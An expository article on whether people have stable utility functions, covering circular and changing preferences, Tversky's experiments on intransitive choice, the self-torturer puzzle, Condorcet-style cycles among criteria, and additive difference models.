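# Circular and changing human preferences, and whether people can be treated as having stable utility functions

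## What it means for a person to have a utility function

In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each option a person might choose, so that the option the person prefers always has the higher number. Economists use these functions to model what people buy and which risks they accept, and some moral philosophers use them to measure how well a person's life is going. Both uses assume that a person's preferences can be ranked and that the ranking stays the same for as long as the function is used. These assumptions are open to doubt, because people sometimes choose A over B, B over C and then C over A, and what they want changes over time. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on circular choice since the 1950s, and they still disagree about how much of it is real.

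The word "utility" can mislead because economists once used it to mean a quantity of pleasure, and they took people to prefer whatever gave them more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and preference then replaced pleasure as the basic notion. In the modern sense, saying that tea has more utility for Ann than coffee means only that she prefers tea, and implies nothing about how much she enjoys either drink.

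### From preferences to numbers

A preference relation lists which option a person prefers in each pair. "A ≻ B" means that the person prefers A to B. A person who likes both equally is indifferent between them. Two axioms, or general consistency rules, matter here. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and the same rule applies to indifference.

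Completeness is plausible for simple choices, such as between sandwiches, but less so for larger matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. A sensible person may have no view on how these compare. Whether preferences are complete also depends on what a preference is. If it is only a disposition to choose, completeness is guaranteed, since the person has to pick something. But most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that one option is better, and a person may have no judgment about some pairs of options. Many decision theorists therefore require only that the person could fill these gaps without violating transitivity.

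A preference cycle does more damage than a gap. The proof takes two lines:

If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function u can represent those preferences. It would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible because u(A) can't be greater than itself.

A more complicated formula for u would not help, because the argument assumes nothing about the formula.

Where there are no cycles or gaps, and the options are finite in number, a utility function always exists. Give each option a number equal to how many of the others it beats. If A ≻ B, then by transitivity A beats everything that B beats, and it beats B as well, so its number is higher by at least one. Options that the person likes equally beat the same rivals and share a number. Someone who ranks soup above pasta and pasta above salad gets 2, 1 and 0. Try the same count on a cycle of three and each option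 beats exactly one other, which gives 1, 1, 1 and loses every preference in the list. The psychologist Amos Tversky, whose experiments on circular choice began much of the modern debate, stated the general result: according to Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, transitivity is necessary for such a scale and, if the options are finite or countable, also sufficient. (He took completeness for granted.)

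A person has a utility function over a finite set of options if and only if their preferences rank those options completely and transitively. The person doesn't have to calculate anything, be selfish, or know that the function exists.

### Ranking options and weighing gambles

So far the numbers show only the order of a person's preferences, which is why economists call the function ordinal. Any other numbers in the same order would represent the preferences equally well, so averages of them are meaningless. Suppose one coin toss yields an option numbered 2 or an option numbered 4, and another yields 0 or 5. The first toss has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. If the 5 is raised to 10, the four options stay in the same order, but the second toss now has the higher average, 5 against 3.

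To evaluate gambles, we need numbers that measure the distances between options as well as their order. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive these numbers from preferences among lotteries. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale. Bangkok therefore gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature, but her preferences determine the rest of the scale.

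This construction works only if her preferences among lotteries obey two axioms beyond completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that when B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Some people balk at this: they say that no chance of death, however small, would be worth $10, although they would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence requires that whoever likes A at least as much as B also likes "A with probability p, otherwise C" at least as much as "B with probability p, otherwise C". Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person satisfies all four axioms exactly when some function u exists such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, i.e. the average of u over the prizes, each weighted by its probability. (They also assumed that she treats a lottery over lotteries as the single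 lottery it amounts to.)

Many people break independence without any sign of a cycle. The best-known case comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In one version there are a hundred tickets, and the first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. The second choice is between $2,500 on 33 tickets and $2,400 on 34, with nothing on the rest. Many people take the certain sum in the first choice and the $2,500 gamble in the second. In terms of expected utility, the first answer implies

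0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0),

and the second implies the reverse, so no function u fits both. An ordinal function fits easily. Someone may rank the certain sum first, the gamble offered against it second, the $2,500 gamble third and the $2,400 gamble last, and the numbers 4, 3, 2, 1 represent that ranking. Evidence against expected utility theory is therefore not by itself evidence that people lack utility functions. For that one needs cycles, or gaps.

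### Cycles, changed rankings and slips

Circular answers do not prove that a person has circular preferences. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober distinguish two meanings of "inconsistent preference". It can mean that a person wants different things at different times, or that what the person wants breaks the axioms. A person may also answer wrongly. Suppose someone answers three questions in turn, picking A over B, B over C, and C over A. The table shows three histories that could produce these answers.

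| What is going on | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle held throughout | prefers A, picks A | prefers B, picks B | prefers C, picks C |
| Ranking changes before the last question | ranks A, B, C; picks A | ranks A, B, C; picks B | now ranks C, A, B; picks C |
| Fixed ranking with one slip | ranks A, B, C; picks A | ranks A, B, C; picks B | still ranks A, B, C; picks C by mistake |

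Only the person in the top row lacks a utility function. The person in the middle row has one function and later another, while the person in the bottom row has the same function throughout but gives one answer that doesn't match it. Even infrequent errors can produce this record. If a person with the fixed ranking A, B, C has an independent one-in-ten chance of error on each question, the chance of exactly this record is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8 per cent.

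Counting a person's answers to repeated questions cannot always show whether their preferences are circular. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) describes two imaginary people who each answer all three questions in a hundred rounds. The first always has a transitive ranking, but it changes between rounds: A, B, C in 33 rounds, C, A, B in 33, and B, C, A in 34. The second has a cycle in every round, running one way in 66 rounds and the opposite way in 34. The first person picks A over B 66 times, B over C 67 times and C over A 67 times. For the second, all three totals are 66. Both people violate weak stochastic transitivity, which applies the transitivity rule to these majorities. Both sets of totals also fit a mixture model, in which a person's ranking is always transitive but varies from moment to moment. To tell the two people apart, a researcher would have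 to look at the combination of answers within each round.

Mistakes alone are easier to rule out as the explanation in this example. Any fixed ranking conflicts with at least one of the three majority choices, so a person with a fixed ranking would have to answer that question wrongly about two times in three. The error model that Birnbaum favours allows only error rates below one half.

The line between a slip and a brief change of mind is partly a matter of interpretation. Economists commonly suppose that a person picks x over y when u(x) − u(y) + ε > 0, where ε is a random amount that varies between occasions. One can read ε as a mistake in acting on a fixed ranking, or as part of what the person wants at that moment, in which case the ranking itself has changed. *Stochastic choice and preferences* interprets random utility models the second way, whereas Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues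 (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic*, treat the random term as a source of error. The two readings make different predictions over longer periods, because a change of mind is more likely to last than a slip. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs*, therefore ask the same question twice within one block of trials and again in later blocks. They count disagreement within a block as error, while a shift between blocks can count as a change in the person's true preferences.

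People might also vary their answers on purpose, for example to hedge between two gambles. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested this in three experiments. People sometimes let a coin decide when the experimenters offered one, but how often they did so did not match how often they changed their answers to repeated questions. When the coin cost money, 165 of 221 participants never used it. Closeness to indifference between the two gambles did account for the changed answers, with people less consistent the closer they were to indifference. One would expect this pattern from a steady utility function with some noise around it.

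### The dispute in its plain form

*Humans don't generally have utility functions*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that at least some people have no utility function, because their preferences are sometimes circular and no utility function can represent circular preferences. One commenter agrees that people are inconsistent but argues that they do have utility functions, which change quickly and for trivial reasons. The commenter concedes that in the long run this would be "near-indistinguishable" from having none, but holds that at a single instant the description is still true enough for decision theory to use. Another participant replies that this makes the claim empty, and that it is also wrong. In this participant's example, someone who prefers McCain to Clinton, Clinton to Obama and Obama to McCain, each for a different reason, has not changed their mind between comparisons,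 yet cannot choose when asked to pick one of the three.

Examples can't settle the factual point for either side, because the proposed examples fit any row of the table. The post itself shows how easy it is to mistake the source of a cycle. An earlier version used majorities of American voters, until a reader pointed out that majority preferences can be circular even when no voter's are. If one voter ranks A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Birnbaum's imaginary person with the varying ranking produces the same cycle by holding each of these three rankings at different times.

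The objection that the theory is empty is harder to answer. If a person's utility function can change between any two choices, each choice can have its own function, and no series of choices could count against the theory. The claim that people have changing utility functions has empirical content only if it limits how fast the functions can change or what can change them.

Other defenders go further and construct a utility function for everyone. A participant in a similar discussion, *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, proposes assigning 1 to whatever the person does at each step and 0 to everything else. This does not contradict the two-line proof, because the options are now particular acts at particular times rather than A, B and C, and no one faces the same act twice. The method works for any behaviour, but one can assign the numbers only after the person has acted.

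Redescribing the options is sometimes legitimate, though. The post mentions that people value a toaster more when a more expensive one is next to it, and concludes that they must value the toaster more than the same toaster. The philosopher John Broome would reply that if the setting changes what the option is for the person, a full description should include the setting, which removes the contradiction. That seems right for someone who worries about looking extravagant. But if a shopper would insist that the second toaster makes no difference, including it in the description preserves the utility function by misdescribing what the shopper cares about.

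### Describing, predicting and advising

How useful a changing utility function is depends on its purpose. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces philosophers' interest in decision theory to two questions: how people ought to act, and what their actions reveal about their minds. When considering the evidence on circular and changing preferences, it helps to divide the second question into describing a person's past choices and predicting future ones.

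A utility function describes a person's many choices by assigning one number to each option. No set of numbers can represent a true cycle of preferences, while occasional slips only make the fit worse. If the person's ranking changes, a new set of numbers is needed from then on, and the more often this happens, the less the numbers compress the description. Choices that don't fit cannot safely be assumed to be slips. *What Does Structural Noise Measure* (Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi, 2026) examined portfolio choices from four studies and found that the noise term in utility models also absorbs systematic behaviour that the assumed kind of utility function cannot represent.

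A utility function is useful for prediction only if the utilities estimated from some choices also apply to others. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested this within one experiment, estimating each participant's utility function from 20 pairs of lotteries and using it to predict where the same person would choose inconsistently among 37 other pairs. Changing preferences are a bigger problem for prediction than circular ones. If someone reliably picks A over B, B over C and C over A, their choices between pairs are perfectly predictable, although the rule that predicts them is not a utility function. But if their preferences have changed since the estimate, it will mispredict their choices, even if those preferences were consistent when measured.

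Anyone who advises or acts for another person has to decide which of that person's preferences should count. If the adviser can recognise a choice as a slip, they should follow the ranking behind it. If the client's preferences are circular, the adviser has no best option to recommend, because the client prefers some other option to each one. Circular preferences may also expose the client to a money pump, a series of individually acceptable trades that ends where it began with less money. When rankings change, the adviser has to choose between the client's current preferences and those the client will have when living with the result, and data on past choices cannot settle which to follow. Even a stable utility function could mislead an adviser, because people also choose out of duty or for the sake of others. Someone who gives away a tenth of her salary from a sense of justice may have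 a stable utility function that ranks giving above keeping, but a trustee would be wrong to treat that function as a measure of her own welfare.

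## Everyday cases and thought experiments in which preferences run in a circle

### The car buyer

Tversky told a story about a car buyer to suggest that preference cycles also occur outside the laboratory. The customer sets out to buy the plainest version of a compact car, for $2,089. The salesman offers power steering, which would bring the price to $2,167, and the customer takes it because the extra money seems negligible. For the same reason he adds a good radio for $47, power brakes for $64, and eventually every other accessory, which brings the bill to $2,593. He then finds that he would rather have the plain car, because the accessories together are not worth $504 to him.

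The plain car is C₀, the car with one accessory is C₁, and so on up to the full car, Cₙ. The customer prefers each car to the one before it, but he prefers C₀ to Cₙ. This preference cycle has more than three members, and no utility function can represent it. If he had a utility function, and $504 was too much for the whole set, he would have thought that at least one accessory did not improve the car.

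The customer treats each small cost as negligible, but together they add up to a sum he cannot neglect. Power steering raises the price by less than 4 per cent, and all the accessories together raise it by 24 per cent. He could fall into the cycle even if he gave the small sums some weight. Suppose there are seven accessories at $72 each, that each is worth 60 points to him, and that a price difference of d dollars bothers him by d²/200 points. A difference of $72 then bothers him by about 26 points, so he accepts every accessory. But the total of $504 bothers him by 1,270 points, and the seven accessories are worth only 420. If each dollar bothered him by one point, he would refuse each accessory and also the full set. Tversky proved more generally that when options differ on three or more features, and a person compares them feature by feature and adds up the advantages, cycles are ruled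 out only if every difference counts in strict proportion to its size.

### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a sharper case in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. At the start of each week he may try out and compare the settings before the dial returns to where it was. He can then stay put or advance by one setting, but he can never go back. Each advance earns him $10,000. He cannot feel any difference in comfort between one setting and the next, so every week he seems to have the same good reason to advance. But he can feel the difference between settings that are far apart, and the high ones are so painful that he would gladly give up his whole fortune to return to 0.

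The car buyer could say that he wasn't paying attention or that he changed his mind, but the self-torturer has tried the settings and can see in advance where the steps lead. Each step is also supposed to make no difference that he can feel, whereas the car buyer's $47 is a small but real sum.

Most of us are like the self-torturer in some way, according to *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, which notes that we like to eat but also care about our appearance. White (2017) illustrates the puzzle with the choice of whether to have a doughnut today, which has a definite benefit and no harm worth mentioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) lists self-destructive addiction and environmental damage among the familiar problems in which each choice seems to suit a person's concerns but the series of choices does not. The preferences that generate the puzzle are also ordinary. Tenenbaum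 and Raffman point out in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that most people want more money and less pain, and that most would not accept any amount of money for a long period of torture.

### Must some step make a difference?

Defenders of transitivity reply that the story cannot be true as told. Suppose the man feels no discomfort at 0, and every setting feels exactly like the one before. Then he feels no discomfort at 1, at 2, and so on up to 1,000, where he is supposed to be in agony. Voorhoeve and Binmore argue in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* that at least one step must therefore change how he feels. This is true however small the steps are and however dull his senses. Even a crude meter that registers only whole kilovolts will jump from 0 to 1 at some point as the voltage gradually rises.

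On this view, the man's weekly comparisons reflect the limits of his perception, not what he values. Voorhoeve and Binmore imagine someone who goes straight from 0 to setting 750 and reports "great pain" 51 per cent of the time and "very great pain" 49 per cent. At setting 751, also reached straight from 0, the percentages are reversed. When the person moves back and forth between 750 and 751, each report is given half the time at both settings. Comparing the two settings with each other hides a difference that shows up when each is compared with 0. Memory could have a similar effect if the man remembers the earlier sensation as more like the present one than it was.

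If a step up the dial increases the man's pain, he faces an ordinary trade-off between pain and money. Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, proposed recording how often he describes each setting as "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. Since the two ends of the dial feel different, these frequencies must differ between some adjacent settings. In Voorhoeve and Binmore's illustration, he is slightly uncomfortable 18 per cent of the time at setting 10 and 19 per cent at setting 11. He then has to ask whether $10,000 is worth one more hour of slight discomfort in every hundred for the rest of his life. Somewhere along the dial, the answer to such questions should become no.

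Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the man may care only about how he feels now, not about how he would describe the setting on other occasions. They also offer a parallel case with no hidden tipping point. Suppose each cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. The choice is then the same every time, yet many smokers want the next cigarette while thinking that a lifetime of smoking is not worth the disease.

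This example shows that a cycle can arise without imperceptible sensations, but it is less successful as a defence of the smoker. Let v be the pleasure of a cigarette, p the chance that it causes cancer, and H the harm of cancer. Anyone who weighs risks by expected utility and accepts a single cigarette must think v is greater than pH. Then n cigarettes bring pleasure nv, which is greater than npH, and the chance of cancer from all of them is at most np, so whoever finds each cigarette worth the risk should find the whole habit worth it. A smoker who disagrees is probably rounding a very small chance down to zero, much as the car buyer rounds down $47.

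In *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson compares the puzzle with the sorites, the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Philosophers widely agree that some single grain does make the difference, although which one may be unknowable or indeterminate. Elson illustrates the point with a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a heap of stones that marks a path. The cairn is worth 200 units of utility to him and needs exactly 15 stones. Each stone takes half an hour and loses him 4 units in missed television, and he has ten hours of daylight. He can delay starting for two and a half hours and still finish with 200 − 60 = 140 units. If he waits another half-hour, he has time for only 14 stones, which are worth nothing. If there is no set number of stones that makes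 a cairn, some delay still ruins the project, but the shepherd cannot tell which one.

In the same way, Elson thinks, at least one turn of the dial is not worth the $10,000 the man gets for it. In his illustrative model, the man gains 5 units of utility from the money at each step, and the pain after n steps subtracts about 1.333ⁿ units in total. His net utility, 5n − 1.333ⁿ, is highest after ten steps, so he should stop there. After sixteen steps, it is lower than at the start. A real person's utilities are vaguer, so the best stopping point is less exact, but it still exists.

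One consequence is that the man ought to prefer setting 999 to setting 1,000, although he cannot feel the difference and the last step pays $10,000. Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, finds this counterintuitive and denies that the case is a true sorites. In a sorites, one can drop the premise that a single grain makes no difference, but Asgeirsson argues that here the claim that each step is worth taking follows from the set-up itself. Whether that is right depends on what "cannot feel any difference" means. If it covers every way of comparing two settings, Voorhoeve and Binmore's argument shows that the set-up is impossible. If it covers only comparisons between neighbours, the set-up is possible but no longer guarantees that a step does the man no harm.

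### Living with the cycle or revising it

By Asgeirsson's account, Quinn thought the self-torturer's mistake was to treat every week as a fresh start. Quinn's advice was to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though the man would prefer one more step when he gets there. Quinn also held that "better than" is transitive, so a reasonable person may prefer an option that isn't better. Tenenbaum and Raffman do without the fixed stopping point. On their view, the man has two vague projects, making enough money and living a relatively painless life. No single step defeats either project, so he may stop anywhere within a fuzzy range, even if the next step looks better when he considers it alone. Both proposals leave his preferences circular, so neither gives him a utility function over the settings.

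Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest that the self-torturer revise his preferences by comparing each setting, with its pain and its money, to setting 0 instead of to its neighbours. Suppose he would need $60,000 at setting 0 to be as well off as at setting 11, but would pay up to $50,000 to stay at 0 rather than move to setting 749. Then 11 is better than 749. Because this method gives each setting a single number, it always produces a ranking without cycles, so the result cannot show that he had a ranking all along.

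Their cross-checks are more informative. The man can ask himself whether he would choose setting 11 in a direct comparison with setting 749, and whether he gets the same order when he measures from setting 1,000. If the answers agree, we can reasonably say that he already had a ranking and that comparing neighbouring settings distorted it. If they disagree, Voorhoeve and Binmore advise him to decide which answers he trusts and keep revising until the conflict is gone, in which case he would be making a ranking rather than discovering one.

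### Several criteria in one head

Preferences can form a cycle without a long chain of small steps. Suppose a woman is choosing between three flats and scores each out of ten for rent, commute and space, where a higher score is better.

| Flat | Rent | Commute | Space | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 5 | 18 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 2 | 17 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 8 | 19 |

Suppose a woman is choosing between three flats. From best to worst, the flats rank A, B, C on rent, B, C, A on commute, and C, A, B on space. If she prefers whichever flat wins on more criteria, she prefers A to B (rent and space), B to C (rent and commute) and C to A (commute and space). This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it for elections.

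Counting wins is easy, but it ignores the margins. Flat C loses to B by one point on rent and three on commute, and beats it by six on space. If she added up the scores instead, she would rank the flats C, A, B, and no cycle could arise because each flat would have a single total. Someone who always counts wins will not often meet a cycle by chance. Three criteria can rank three options in 216 combinations, of which 12, or one in 18, produce a cycle. Real criteria are not independent, since larger flats usually cost more, so the true proportion could be higher or lower.

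The forum example about McCain, Clinton and Obama has a similar structure. In *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, Veit (2024) takes a comparison with sport from the economist Paul Anand. A low-ranked team may have just the right line-up to beat the champions, and nobody finds that paradoxical.

Readers of *Humans don't generally have utility functions* pointed out that a cycle in an election isn't evidence that any voter has circular preferences, because the three rankings belong to three different people. In the flats example, one person does the counting, so the circular preferences are her own.

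Another commenter on the post connected the two cases by imagining an agent whose decisions are made by a committee of perfectly rational members, each with their own utility function. The committee might vote, or it might draw lots to decide whose ranking to follow. With the three rankings of the flats, a committee that votes picks A over B every time and has a stable cycle, while one that draws lots picks A over B about two times in three, and its choices fit a mixture model. A person who feels torn could resemble either committee, so the feeling alone does not show whether their preferences are circular or just unsteady.

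### Why people rarely notice their own cycles

Tversky gave reasons why people with circular preferences are usually unaware of them. People regard transitivity as a matter of logic, so admitting to a cycle would mean admitting to an error in reasoning. Someone who does notice a conflict can attribute it to a change of taste, because everyday choices seldom repeat under the same conditions. The car buyer, for instance, can say that he came to value the accessories less.

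Some preferences only appear circular because the person's situation changes between choices. Veit describes a man at a buffet who takes steak, then salad on his second visit and sliced peaches on his third, with all three dishes available each time. His preferences are not circular, because after the first visit he is less hungry and is choosing between salad, peaches and a second steak.

Tversky's remaining reason is that people discard options as they go. The woman looking for a flat might compare A with B, keep A, then see C and take it. She never compares C with B, and two comparisons cannot form a cycle. If she had started with B and C, she would have kept B and then taken A, and if she had started with C and A, she would have ended up with B. Where she lives depends on the order of the viewings, and in each case she could sincerely say that she chose the best flat. The car buyer discovers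 his cycle only because he thinks of the plain car again at the end.

People's confidence that their preferences are transitive is therefore weak evidence that cycles are rare. The examples are equally weak evidence that cycles are common, because their inventors chose the options to produce one. They do show that a person can reach a cycle without changing their mind, by steps that most people would recognise from their own decisions. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, went much further and suggested that in many economic situations utility theory does not even approximate individuals' preferences. Examples cannot support so broad a claim. Tversky found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity in the early experiments, including May's, although he suspected that their statistical tests were too weak to detect one. He also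 thought that shortcuts such as ignoring small differences usually approximate a person's true preferences well, since the world is not normally arranged to exploit them. A salesman who brings up the accessories one at a time may exploit them, however.

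## Experiments designed to produce circular choices

The car buyer and the woman looking for a flat are invented examples, so their cycles show only what could happen. Experimenters who wanted to find real cycles usually began with a theory of how people compare options. They worked out which options should produce circular choices if the theory was right, and offered those options to students. Such a theory also predicts the direction of the cycle. The direction is often better evidence than the number of cycles, because someone who answers the three questions by tossing a coin gives circular answers a quarter of the time, but equally often in each direction.

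### Three marriage partners

May, a mathematician, presented one of the first experiments on transitivity at a meeting in Chicago in 1952. He asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, x, y and z. From best to worst, the order was x-y-z on intelligence, y-z-x on beauty and z-x-y on wealth. The students compared each pair at a different time and could not say that they liked both partners equally.

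Seventeen of them (27 per cent) chose x over y, y over z and z over x. If the students had chosen by tossing coins, about 15 or 16 would have made circular choices, but in both directions. All 17 cycles ran in the same direction, which would happen by chance about once in 65,000 times. May supposed that these students were counting qualities. The three orders have the same pattern as those of the flats, so anyone who counts qualities will make the same circular choices.

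The other 45 students gave transitive answers. Because he asked each question only once, we can't tell whether a student would have given the same circular answers a week later. In a similar modern study, *Transitive Mate Preferences*, people chose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners, for short relationships and for long ones. Four models with transitive preferences all accounted for the choices better than four models that allow cycles.

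### Small differences that add up

Counting qualities is one way into a cycle. Another is to ignore small differences on the most important feature. Suppose an employer is comparing three candidates:

| Candidate | IQ score | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | 121 | 6 |
| B | 124 | 4 |
| C | 127 | 2 |

She cares far more about intelligence than experience, but she knows that IQ scores are imprecise. If two scores differ by more than 3 points, she takes the candidate with the higher score. Otherwise she takes the more experienced one. A and B are only 3 points apart, so she takes A, who has more experience. For the same reason she takes B over C. But A and C are 6 points apart, so she takes C, who has the higher score, and her preferences are circular.

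Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. It is lexicographic because the employer compares features in order of importance, just as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter, then their second. It is a semiorder because she treats close scores as equal. Each of her decisions is sensible in itself, but, as with the car buyer, the gaps she ignores add up to one large enough to affect her choice.

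To catch people using this rule, an experimenter has to know which features they look at and how large a difference they ignore, and both vary from person to person. One student may judge a gamble by its odds and prizes, another by its average payout and risk. Tversky therefore displayed the features so plainly that everyone would be likely to use them, and analysed each person's choices separately.

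### Five gambles

His first experiment used five gambles. Each paid a prize or nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The students saw the prizes as numbers but the chances of winning only as the black part of a disc, so a difference of 25 cents in the prize was much easier to judge than a difference of 1/24 in the chance. Tversky expected some students to ignore the chances and take the larger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the list. He expected the same students to choose e over a, because the difference in chances between those two was obvious.

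In a preliminary session, eighteen Harvard undergraduates chose three times between each pair of neighbours and three times between a and e. To continue, a student had to favour the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and to favour e over a. The eight students who qualified came back once a week for five weeks and made each of the ten possible comparisons four times per session, for a total of 20 choices per pair. Mixing in comparisons between other gambles made earlier answers harder to remember. At the end of a session, the student played one of the chosen gambles for real money.

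Six of the eight had circular majorities, all in the expected direction. The student whom Tversky listed first chose a over b 15 times out of 20, b over c 17 times, c over d 16 times and d over e 17 times, but then chose e over a 17 times. The student's willingness to go for the larger prize fell steadily as the gap in chances grew:

| Gap in the chance of winning | How often this student took the larger prize |
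|---|---|
| 1/24 | 65 of 80 |
| 2/24 | 39 of 60 |
| 3/24 | 17 of 40 |
| 4/24 | 3 of 20 |

If this student had applied a strict semiorder and slipped equally often at every gap, the choices would have switched abruptly at some gap size. The student seems to have given small gaps some weight, but not much.

The largest gap a person ignores also determines which cycles an experimenter can find. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, work this out for the five gambles. Someone who ignores gaps of up to 3/24 will form a cycle only across all five. If the limit is 2/24, four gambles in a row are enough, and if it is 1/24, three are. An experimenter who offered only a, b and c could therefore find cycles only in people whose limit is 1/24.

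To check whether luck could explain the majorities, Tversky used a likelihood ratio test. It compares how probable a student's choices are under two assumptions. The first lets the probability of each choice equal the frequency with which the student made it. The second sets the probabilities that conflict with transitivity to one half, the nearest value that transitivity allows. The test statistic is

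Q = −2 ln (probability of the choices under transitivity ÷ probability without that restriction),

and a large Q counts against transitivity. For the student in the table, Q is 11.8, and 10.8 of that comes from the choices between a and e. Luck would produce so large a value less than one time in a hundred. By this test the violations were significant at the 5 per cent level for five students, and narrowly missed it for the sixth. Regenwetter and colleagues later reconsidered the data and do not accept them as clear evidence of circular preferences.

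One of the remaining two students had favoured e over a in the preliminary session, but chose a over e 17 times out of 20 in the main experiment. Three repetitions in one screening session were not enough to show how a person would choose over the following weeks.

Tversky also tested whether the cycles depended on the exact chances and prizes. He gave 36 other Harvard undergraduates the preliminary test with the original gambles and with two altered sets. In one he doubled the steps between the chances of winning, and in the other he reduced the steps between the prizes from 25 cents to 10. Thirteen students met the condition for circularity with the original gambles, six with the larger steps in chances and eight with the smaller steps in prizes. Someone choosing at random would meet it 5 times in 32, so random choice would produce five or six circular students out of 36. The original gambles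 produced about twice that number, and the altered sets produced at most a few more than that number.

### College applicants

In the second experiment, which used no money, 36 undergraduates had to decide which of two applicants a college should admit. A bar chart showed how each applicant ranked in intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. The applicant who ranked higher in intellectual ability ranked lower in the other two.

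In the preliminary session, the students compared ten applicants in all 45 possible pairs. Tversky kept the 15 students who mostly ignored ability when two applicants were close on it and mostly followed it when they were far apart. He used their answers to estimate each student's limit, the largest difference in ability the student ignored, and created five new applicants to fit it. Neighbouring applicants differed by 3 points on ability, 6 on stability and 10 on social facility for students with a low limit, and by 12, 16 and 23 points for the two students with the highest limit.

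About two weeks later, each student compared every pair of new applicants three times. Together, the 15 students chose the less able applicant in 140 of 180 choices between applicants ranked next to each other in ability, but in only 2 of 45 choices between the most and least able of the five.

Five applicants form ten groups of three, and a student's majority choices can be circular in some of these groups by chance, even if the student has a firm ranking. Tversky therefore compared the share of circular groups with the share expected if the students' true majorities were transitive. He found that 30.7 per cent of groups were circular, compared with 19.9 per cent expected under transitivity and 30.2 per cent expected under the semiorder. Fourteen of the 15 students had more circular groups than expected under transitivity. The other student chose the abler applicant every time, despite having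 often ignored small differences two weeks earlier.

The result is less surprising given the instructions, which nearly described the rule. The students had read that intellectual ability would naturally matter most to them, that the other qualities were of some value, and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. The experiment shows that people who follow reasonable-sounding advice can make circular choices without noticing, but it is weaker evidence that they would have used the rule unprompted.

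### Cycles that use all the information

The semiorder ignores part of what the person knows, and it is tempting to blame the cycles on that. Tversky showed that they have a more general source. In his additive difference model, a person who compares x with y goes through the features one at a time. On feature i, the options differ in value by

δᵢ = uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y).

A function φᵢ turns this difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and the person prefers x to y when the total is positive:

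φ₁(δ₁) + φ₂(δ₂) + … + φₙ(δₙ) > 0.

Larger differences count for more, and a disadvantage counts as much as an advantage of the same size. If φ is a straight line, every difference counts in proportion to its size, and the person chooses as if they had given each option a total score. If φ stays almost flat for small differences and then jumps, the model approaches the semiorder.

By Tversky's theorem, only straight lines rule out cycles when there are three or more features, as noted for the car buyer. With two features, the two functions need only have the same shape, apart from the unit of measurement. Squaring the differences on both features, for example, would not create cycles, because the larger of two numbers is still the larger after squaring. With one feature, cycles cannot occur.

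The three flats from the earlier example can illustrate a curved function. On rent, commute and space, A scored 9, 4 and 5; B scored 6, 9 and 2; and C scored 5, 6 and 8. Suppose the woman now squares each difference, keeping its sign, instead of counting wins, because one large drawback bothers her more than several small ones.

| Comparison | Rent | Commute | Space | Sum of differences | Sum of squares with signs |
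|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | +3 | −5 | +3 | +1 | 9 − 25 + 9 = −7 |
| B minus C | +1 | +3 | −6 | −2 | 1 + 9 − 36 = −26 |
| C minus A | −4 | +2 | +3 | +1 | −16 + 4 + 9 = −3 |

All three totals in the last column are negative, so she prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. She has used every score, and her preferences still form a cycle, in the opposite direction from the one she got by counting wins.

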